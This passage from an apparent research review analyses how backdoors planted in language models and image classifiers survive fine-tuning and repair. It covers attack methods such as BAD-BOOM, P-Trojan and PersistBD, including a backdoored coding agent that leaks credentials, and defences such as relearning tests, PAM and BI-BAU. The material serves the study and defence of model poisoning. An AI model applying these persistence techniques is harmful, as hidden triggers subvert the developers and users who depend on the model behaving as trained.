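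The team tested BAD-BOOM on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights and on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The backdoors made the models refuse requests or produce text with a chosen sentiment. After poisoning the models, the team fine-tuned them on data without triggers, for sentiment classification, school mathematics or general instructions. The team compared BAD-BOOM with AdamW, a standard training method, and with plain SAM.

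*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that BAD-BOOM kept the attack success rate high across these models, attacks and tasks, with competitive performance on ordinary prompts. The abstract doesn't give the rates, so readers can't tell from it how much Fisher weighting adds to the benefit of SAM alone. The backdoor's persistence also doesn't prove that a wider basin is the cause, because the training could also have made the backdoor stronger or changed the direction of later updates. Repeating the map after BAD-BOOM training, with the same directions and distances, would test the wider-basin explanation more directly.

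### Persistence through aligned gradients

A rival account concerns the slope of the backdoor loss. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack that chooses a trigger for which the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss point in similar directions. Clean training should then also strengthen the backdoor.

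The target task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2, a standard dataset. After planting the backdoor, the group fine-tuned each model on clean SST-2 examples and then on programming and mathematics. They compared P-Trojan with a trigger chosen only to make the backdoor loss low:

| Model | How the trigger was chosen | ASR at release | After clean SST-2 | After code and mathematics |
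|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Low backdoor loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Aligned gradients | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both kinds of trigger worked every time at release, so optimising the trigger is not enough to make a backdoor persist. The difference in persistence must come from something the initial attack success rate (ASR) does not measure, such as the angle between the gradients, the curvature or how far the model was from changing its answer.

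The theory behind P-Trojan gives an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. With simplified notation, it is

L_b(w + D) ≤ L_b(w) + ½βΔ² − cΔ cos φ

where Δ is the most that fine-tuning can move the weights, φ is the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, and c is a positive constant that depends on the size of the gradients. The constant β limits the curvature. The formula guarantees that the backdoor loss will not rise if

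cos φ ≥ βΔ/(2c)

Flatness therefore affects the condition only through a constant that Cui and colleagues assume. They do not measure this constant or try to reduce it.

β could have a large effect. If c is 1 and cos φ is 0.6, the guarantee holds up to a distance of 0.06 when β is 20 and up to 1.2 when β is 1. Cui and colleagues state that fine-tuning cannot raise the backdoor loss when the gradients are perfectly aligned, but by their formula this also requires Δ to be at most 2c/β, because curvature can outweigh the slope on a longer move.

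The group's own measurements suggest that alignment is only part of the explanation. A conventional backdoor had a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the clean task, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. For P-Trojan, the similarity was 0.60 and the ASR stayed at 100%. The backdoor with the higher similarity survived better, which fits the theory. But 0.20 is positive, so if only the slope mattered, clean training would have strengthened the conventional backdoor too. Either curvature outweighed the slope, the gradients changed direction during training, or the measured similarity was a poor guide to the weights.

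The last possibility arises because Cui and colleagues compare gradients with respect to the last layer's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token there, rather than with respect to the weights. Their proof relies on alignment in the embeddings implying alignment in the weights, which is not generally true. For example, a backdoor gradient of (1, 2) and a clean gradient of (−1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the weights affect the first embedding coordinate so strongly that its product counts nine times as much as the second's, the inner product in weight space is −9 + 4 = −5. A clean training step then raises the backdoor loss despite the similarity of 0.6.

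The persistence of over 99% also depends partly on what the later training includes. For the two larger models, the group mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the programming and mathematics stage to preserve the original skill. Without these examples, the 1.5-billion-weight model had an ASR of 67% instead of 100%, and its accuracy on SST-2 was 81% instead of 88%. A method that froze some weights kept the ASR at 100% and accuracy at 95%, but the model did badly at programming.

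These results fit the idea that preserving a task also preserves a backdoor tied to it. They also fit a basin explanation, since freezing weights limits how far the model can drift and the extra examples may steer that drift. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* does not report how far the weights moved, so its experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations. *BadCLIP++* combines both explanations for image-text models, arguing that a smaller alignment loss flattens the local loss landscape, which allows larger fine-tuning steps before the backdoor becomes unstable.

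### Gradient measurements in software agents

Zhan and colleagues measured the gradient with respect to the weights in models acting as software agents, which read code and issue commands. The backdoor made the agent leak credentials. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary programming work lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively.

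They measured two properties before SFT. Backdoor strength is the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. Gradient compatibility is

C = g_b·g_c/‖g_b‖

which is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. If C is negative, a small clean training step raises the backdoor loss. It was negative in all three conventionally backdoored models, between −0.079 and −0.135.

Zhan and colleagues then refined the models to raise both properties, using an attack called PersistBD:

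| Model | Strength, before and after refinement | Compatibility, before and after refinement | ASR after SFT, without and with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5, 11.5 | −0.121, +0.001 | 8%, 21% |
| 7B | 10.9, 14.3 | −0.079, +0.016 | 20%, 74% |
| 30B | 10.0, 16.1 | −0.135, +0.024 | 7%, 37% |

The starting loss cannot explain why strength matters. A strength of 10.9 corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002, and a strength of 14.3 to about 0.0000006. Both are negligible compared with the increase in loss needed to change the model's answer.

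Strength is better understood as a margin. With two possible outputs, let z again be the score of the attacker's output minus the score of the other. The backdoor loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) when z is large, so strength is approximately z. The preferred output changes when z reaches zero. If fine-tuning lowers z at the same rate in two models, the one that starts at 14.3 can move about 31% further than the one that starts at 10.9. A stronger backdoor can therefore have a wider basin even if nobody trained it for flatness. The Hessian at the starting point is close to zero for both models, so it would show little of this difference.

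At the start of clean training, a small step of size η changes the margin by approximately η‖∇z‖C, where C is the compatibility. This holds even when the backdoor loss is tiny, because C depends on the direction of the backdoor gradient, not its length.

To examine strength and compatibility separately, Zhan and colleagues made variants of the 7B model that changed one and kept the other within a narrow range. With compatibility near zero, the ASR after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to up to 95% for the strongest. With strength nearly fixed, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. The controls were approximate, and the variants may also have differed in curvature, which the group did not measure.

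Backdoor strength and compatibility do not predict survival across models. After refinement, the 30B model had a stronger backdoor and higher compatibility than the 7B model, but its attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was half as high. Zhan and colleagues present their analysis as a local approximation because the gradients can change over the 3,000 updates that follow.

Another experiment suggests that the backdoor may survive training partly because the model has little left to learn from the training data. Continuing SFT on the same data for 3,100 more updates lowered the conventional 7B backdoor's ASR only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 updates on new data lowered it to 2%. The new data may have produced larger gradients or moved the weights in different directions. Novelty may not be the only cause, because the new examples were failed attempts at programming tasks, whereas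 the original ones were successful.

After SFT, reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for solving programming problems barely changed the ASR in the main tests. The ASR stayed at 20% for the conventional 7B backdoor and rose from 74% to 76% for the refined one. But this stage used steps a hundredth the size of those in SFT and made a twentieth as many updates, so it may have moved the weights much less. Its failure to remove the backdoors is therefore weak evidence of a wide basin.

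Zhan and colleagues also tried P-Trojan in this setting. Its ASR after SFT was 52%, compared with 40% for the conventional backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. Combining P-Trojan with PersistBD gave 100%. P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence did not carry over to agents, although choosing an aligned trigger still helped. This comparison used an earlier data split in which some examples appeared in both the attacker's and the developer's training sets.

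### Other updates and deliberate repair

Zhao, Xie and colleagues tested only small open models, and the basin they describe may be wider or narrower in larger ones. Chen and colleagues' result for ordinary abilities might suggest that larger models would keep backdoors better, but the conventional backdoors of Zhan and colleagues had about the same ASR after SFT in the 3B and 30B models.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the kind of update. Many users fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a product of two small matrices to each selected weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 update has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning removes backdoors more effectively than LoRA does. A backdoor can therefore survive LoRA even if its basin is narrow in the directions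 that would damage it, because the update cannot easily move the weights in those directions.

Ordinary SFT is also an easier test than a repair designed to remove backdoors. The slides for *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* list three downstream tasks but no such repair. The same team published one that year in *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They propose a form of gradient ascent, which raises a chosen loss instead of lowering it, and report that it removes backdoors while preserving the model's usefulness. Running it on BAD-BOOM models would show whether a basin wide enough to preserve a backdoor through ordinary SFT also preserves it through a repair designed to remove it.

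A defender could also use Fisher information to choose which parts of a model to repair. Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues combine it with activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which parts affect the output. They locate the modules that carry the trigger's effect, then apply low-rank repairs only to the most influential ones. They tested this on poisoned copies of the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. BAD-BOOM smooths the loss around the weights that such a search might select, so it could make them harder to find by curvature, harder to repair, or both.

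## How near repaired models stay to the backdoored weights

Researchers usually judge a repair by the attack success rate (ASR) immediately afterwards. An ASR near zero could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the weights are just outside the backdoor's basin, where a small change would bring them back. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these cases in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

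### The relearning test

They trained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five more passes over about 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the attacker's label. A model with no trace of the backdoor should learn almost nothing about it from so few examples, so if the attack success rate quickly rises again, that suggests the repair left some of the backdoor in place.

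The test had two controls. One was a model that had never had a backdoor. The other was a model repaired by a hypothetical defender who knows the trigger, adds it to a tenth of the clean images, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on the result. The table gives averages over four attacks on ResNet-18, with 5% of the training images poisoned.

| Model | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
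|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the known trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

All five practical repairs have ASRs close to the controls' in the first column but much higher than the controls' in the second. Feature shift tuning had the lowest ASR of the five after repair and nearly the highest after relearning. Relearning restored the backdoor less effectively in some other settings. On the larger ResNet-50, the BadNets backdoor returned to only 17.94% after I-BAU, and when 1% of the training images were poisoned, a pruned blended-image model stayed at 0.82%.

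The test works only with a carefully chosen number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five for BadNets and noted that ten would significantly raise the attack success rate of a clean model too. With more images, the test would measure how fast a network learns a new backdoor.

The known-trigger control also has an advantage because it was trained directly on triggered images with their correct labels. It may therefore predict those labels by too large a margin for a few poisoned examples to overcome. But the model that never had a backdoor had no such training and resisted the poisoned examples almost as well, so a large margin isn't needed to explain a low result.

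Attackers can also revive some repaired backdoors without touching the weights, by modifying the triggered inputs.

### The line between repaired and backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues evaluated models on the straight line from the backdoored weights w₀ to the repaired weights w₁:

w(t) = (1 − t)w₀ + t·w₁

On the line between the two models, the point t = 0.2 is a mixture of 80% backdoored model and 20% repaired model. The backdoor error, measured at each point, is the share of triggered test images that do not receive the attacker's label. Pham and colleagues had used the same kind of line to show that fine-tuned SBL models were still inside the backdoor's basin.

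For every repair, the backdoor error rose from near zero at the backdoored weights w₀ to near 100% at the repaired weights w₁. Min and colleagues call this rise a barrier and conclude that the two models are in separate basins. In research on mode connectivity, a barrier usually means that the error between two good models climbs above the error at both ends. That can't happen here, since the error at the repaired end is already close to its maximum. The rise shows that the repaired model has left the region where the backdoor works, but not that a barrier in the usual sense blocks a return to it.

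The loss on clean images had almost no barrier along the same lines, so the two models share a basin of that loss. The lines from each repaired model to the one repaired with the known trigger had no barrier either, and the backdoor failed all the way along them.

With the known-trigger repair, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, it passed 20% when the backdoored share was only a little over half. Min and colleagues infer that ordinary repairs stop too early, at a point where the ASR is low but the weights are still close to the backdoored model's.

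However, t is a fraction of the line, not a distance, and the group does not report the lengths of the lines. Suppose one repair moves the weights by 1 and the backdoor returns at t = 0.2. The repaired model is 0.8 from the edge of the basin. If another repair moves the weights by 2 and the backdoor returns at t = 0.5, its model is farther from the edge, at 1.0, although its curve looks worse. An early rise in the backdoor error can also mean that the repair moved in a direction where the backdoor loss is steep, without moving any farther.

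Relearning the backdoor also doesn't have to follow the straight line. Let z again be the target class's score minus the true class's on a triggered image, and let ∇z be its gradient with respect to the weights. After repair, z is well below zero, and a training step of size η on that image with the attacker's label raises it by about η‖∇z‖². With η = 0.01 and a gradient of length 10, z rises by about 1 per step and goes from −10 to zero in about 10 steps. With a gradient of length 2, this takes about 250 steps.

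A repair that only weakens the connections from the trigger-detecting neurons to the output could leave ∇z large. The backdoor would then return quickly even if the weights had moved a long way. Feature shift tuning may be such a case. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe it as moving the classifier's weights away from their compromised values. Backdoors in models repaired this way still came back almost completely, so moving the last layer's weights is evidently not enough to keep a backdoor from returning.

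### Path-aware minimization

Better evidence that position along the line matters comes from the repair that Min and colleagues built on it, path-aware minimization (PAM). Like TSC, which uses reordered copies of the network, PAM tries to take the model further from the backdoor. It minimises

L(w + ρ(w₀ − w)/‖w₀ − w‖)

where w is the current set of weights and ρ is a fixed distance. The loss L covers clean images and images with a reconstructed trigger, all with their true labels. At each step, the defender moves from w a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update w. SAM instead shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

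In ordinary fine-tuning on triggered images with true labels, the gradient shrinks once the model labels those images correctly. At PAM's shifted point, a distance ρ closer to w₀, the backdoor may still be partly active, so the gradient is larger and training continues until the model at that point also gives the right labels. PAM therefore leaves a safety margin of roughly ρ along the line to w₀, at least for the reconstructed trigger.

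The results for the blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 show the effect of this margin:

| ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.5 hardly changed the ASR after repair but cut the ASR after relearning by almost three-quarters. A defender who measured only the ASR after repair would have seen little reason to prefer the larger value.

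After relearning, PAM's models had an average ASR of 4.6% over the four attacks on ResNet-18, compared with 92.1% for the repair that supplied PAM's reconstructed triggers. The reconstructed images alone therefore don't explain the improvement. Min and colleagues also combined those images with SAM, which looks for flat regions of the loss. This gave no protection, and the ASR after relearning was at least 92% for every attack. PAM gave much more protection with the same kind of data by stepping towards the backdoored weights.

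PAM costs some clean accuracy, and more on harder datasets:

| Dataset | Accuracy before repair | After PAM | After known-trigger repair | PAM's ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 1.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 73.1% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 7.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the group used a ρ of 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a real defender would not know which attack to prepare for. The suggested rule is to choose ρ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold, such as 92%. This rule at least requires no knowledge of the trigger.

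### Backdoors entangled with the clean task

PAM also needs a reasonable reconstruction of the trigger. In their 2026 work on catastrophic forgetting, Zhu and colleagues argue that this limits PAM against attacks whose backdoor shares features with the clean task. They describe such attacks using two properties from *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which scored 14 attacks and tested 12 defences against them.

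Orthogonality is how close the gradients of the backdoor task and the clean task are to perpendicular. Linearity concerns how simple the backdoor is as a function. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), the underlying argument is that an almost perfectly poisoned network carries out its backdoor through an affine map (a linear map plus a constant). An affine map is a poor description of a backdoor with low linearity.

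Low orthogonality makes repair harder in the cases Zhu and colleagues describe because the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients is below 90 degrees. Clean training then tends to support the backdoor, as in P-Trojan, and pushing against the backdoor damages the clean task. Perpendicular gradients also hinder repair, but they do so by stopping clean fine-tuning from affecting the backdoor.

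The BI-BAU method looks for small changes to clean images that make the backdoored model mislabel them but would not affect a clean model. It does not try to recover the actual trigger. The defender has no clean model, so the method uses the model under repair as a substitute, which becomes a better one as the model improves. The method alternates between finding such changes with the current model and training the model to label the changed images correctly.

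Two extra terms steer this process towards the backdoor. The first favours image changes that shift the network's internal features in the direction of w₀ − w in the last layer, with a limit on how far they may override the features of the original image. The second is a penalty on the weights:

1 / (1 + (w₀ − w)ᵀF(w₀ − w))

F is the Fisher information on the altered images. The penalty is 1 at the backdoored weights and falls to 0.1 when the weighted squared distance reaches 9. BI-BAU thus rewards moving away from the backdoored weights, but only in directions that matter for images resembling triggered ones. An elastic weight consolidation term discourages changes to the weights that matter for clean images.

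Zhu and colleagues ran the relearning test on PAM and BI-BAU, using CIFAR-10. The SIG and Narcissus attacks leave poisoned images correctly labeled, and Refool's trigger imitates a reflection. Adaptive-Blend gives some triggered training images their correct labels and uses a weaker trigger in training than in the attack. The figures are ASRs after relearning, with the version of BI-BAU that does not need to know the target class.

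| Attack | Known-trigger repair | PAM | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 58.1% | 3.6% |
| Refool | 70.8% | 82.5% | 11.6% |
| SIG | 0.0% | 69.6% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.9% |
| Average over ten attacks | 10.0% | 45.2% | 12.5% |

PAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of Narcissus to 0.00%, but relearning raised it back to 72.7%. The results on Narcissus and SIG are convincing evidence that PAM failed, because the known-trigger control's ASR stayed low on both. On Refool, the control's ASR rose to 70.8%, so PAM's 82.5% is only weak evidence of a failure specific to PAM.

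The BadNets result conflicts with the 3.9% that Min and colleagues reported for PAM with the same number of poisoned images. One possible reason is a difference in how many clean images were mixed in during relearning. Min and colleagues used 2% of the training set, while Zhu and colleagues report 0.02%, which would be only ten images and a much harsher test. However, the 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%.

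The comparison may favour BI-BAU as well, because Zhu and colleagues changed its settings for the attacks they knew to be entangled. BI-BAU was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR returned to 96.7% for SIG and 66.7% for Narcissus, although the paper describes the method as keeping the ASR consistently low. The average ASR after relearning was 31.9%, still about half of PAM's 64.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 47.8% to 36.3%.

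The terms that steer BI-BAU towards the backdoor seem to help it resist relearning. In a test on four attacks, training on altered images without any of the extra terms left an ASR of 5.3%, which relearning raised to 65.7%. With the two steering terms added, relearning raised it only to 6.8%, but clean accuracy dropped by about four points. Restoring the terms that protect the clean task recovered most of the lost accuracy. The test added both steering terms together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from distance in weight space.

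Zhu and colleagues then designed stronger versions of two adaptive attacks. During training, the attacker pulls the internal features of triggered images towards those of the target class, which makes the two hard to separate. BI-BAU kept the average ASR after relearning to 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.6 points, from about 92% to 75%, a loss many users would not accept. The researchers accept that an attack that entangles the features even more strongly might get past the defence.

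Neither team tested relearning on backdoors trained for flatness, such as SBL. A wider basin should make the problem worse, because a repair that moves the weights the same distance would leave them closer to the basin's edge or still inside it.

### What a low ASR leaves unmeasured

Inspecting a repaired model's activations instead of retraining it can fail to show how easily the model relearns the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues also computed a score for how closely a repaired model's backdoor-related activations resemble those of the backdoored model. For the blended attack, the score was 0.115 after SAU, a repair that trains on altered images, and 0.116 after BI-BAU. Yet relearning brought the ASR to 45.2% after SAU and 4.3% after BI-BAU.

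Most evaluations don't measure how easily a repaired model relearns the backdoor or how far it is from the backdoored weights. Abad and colleagues surveyed defence papers and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report the attack success rate. They group the common metrics into task performance, detection and running time, none of which covers relearning or distance. A repair that moves a model just outside the basin can therefore get the same published score as one that moves it much further.

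Clean accuracy, the usual measure of how much a repair harms a model, can also obscure large losses in individual classes. Song and colleagues examined D3, a repair that pushes the model away from its backdoored weights. On one CIFAR-100 model, it cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three runs. With a hundred equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points. Other repairs caused similar losses, so moving further from the backdoored weights is not the only possible cause.
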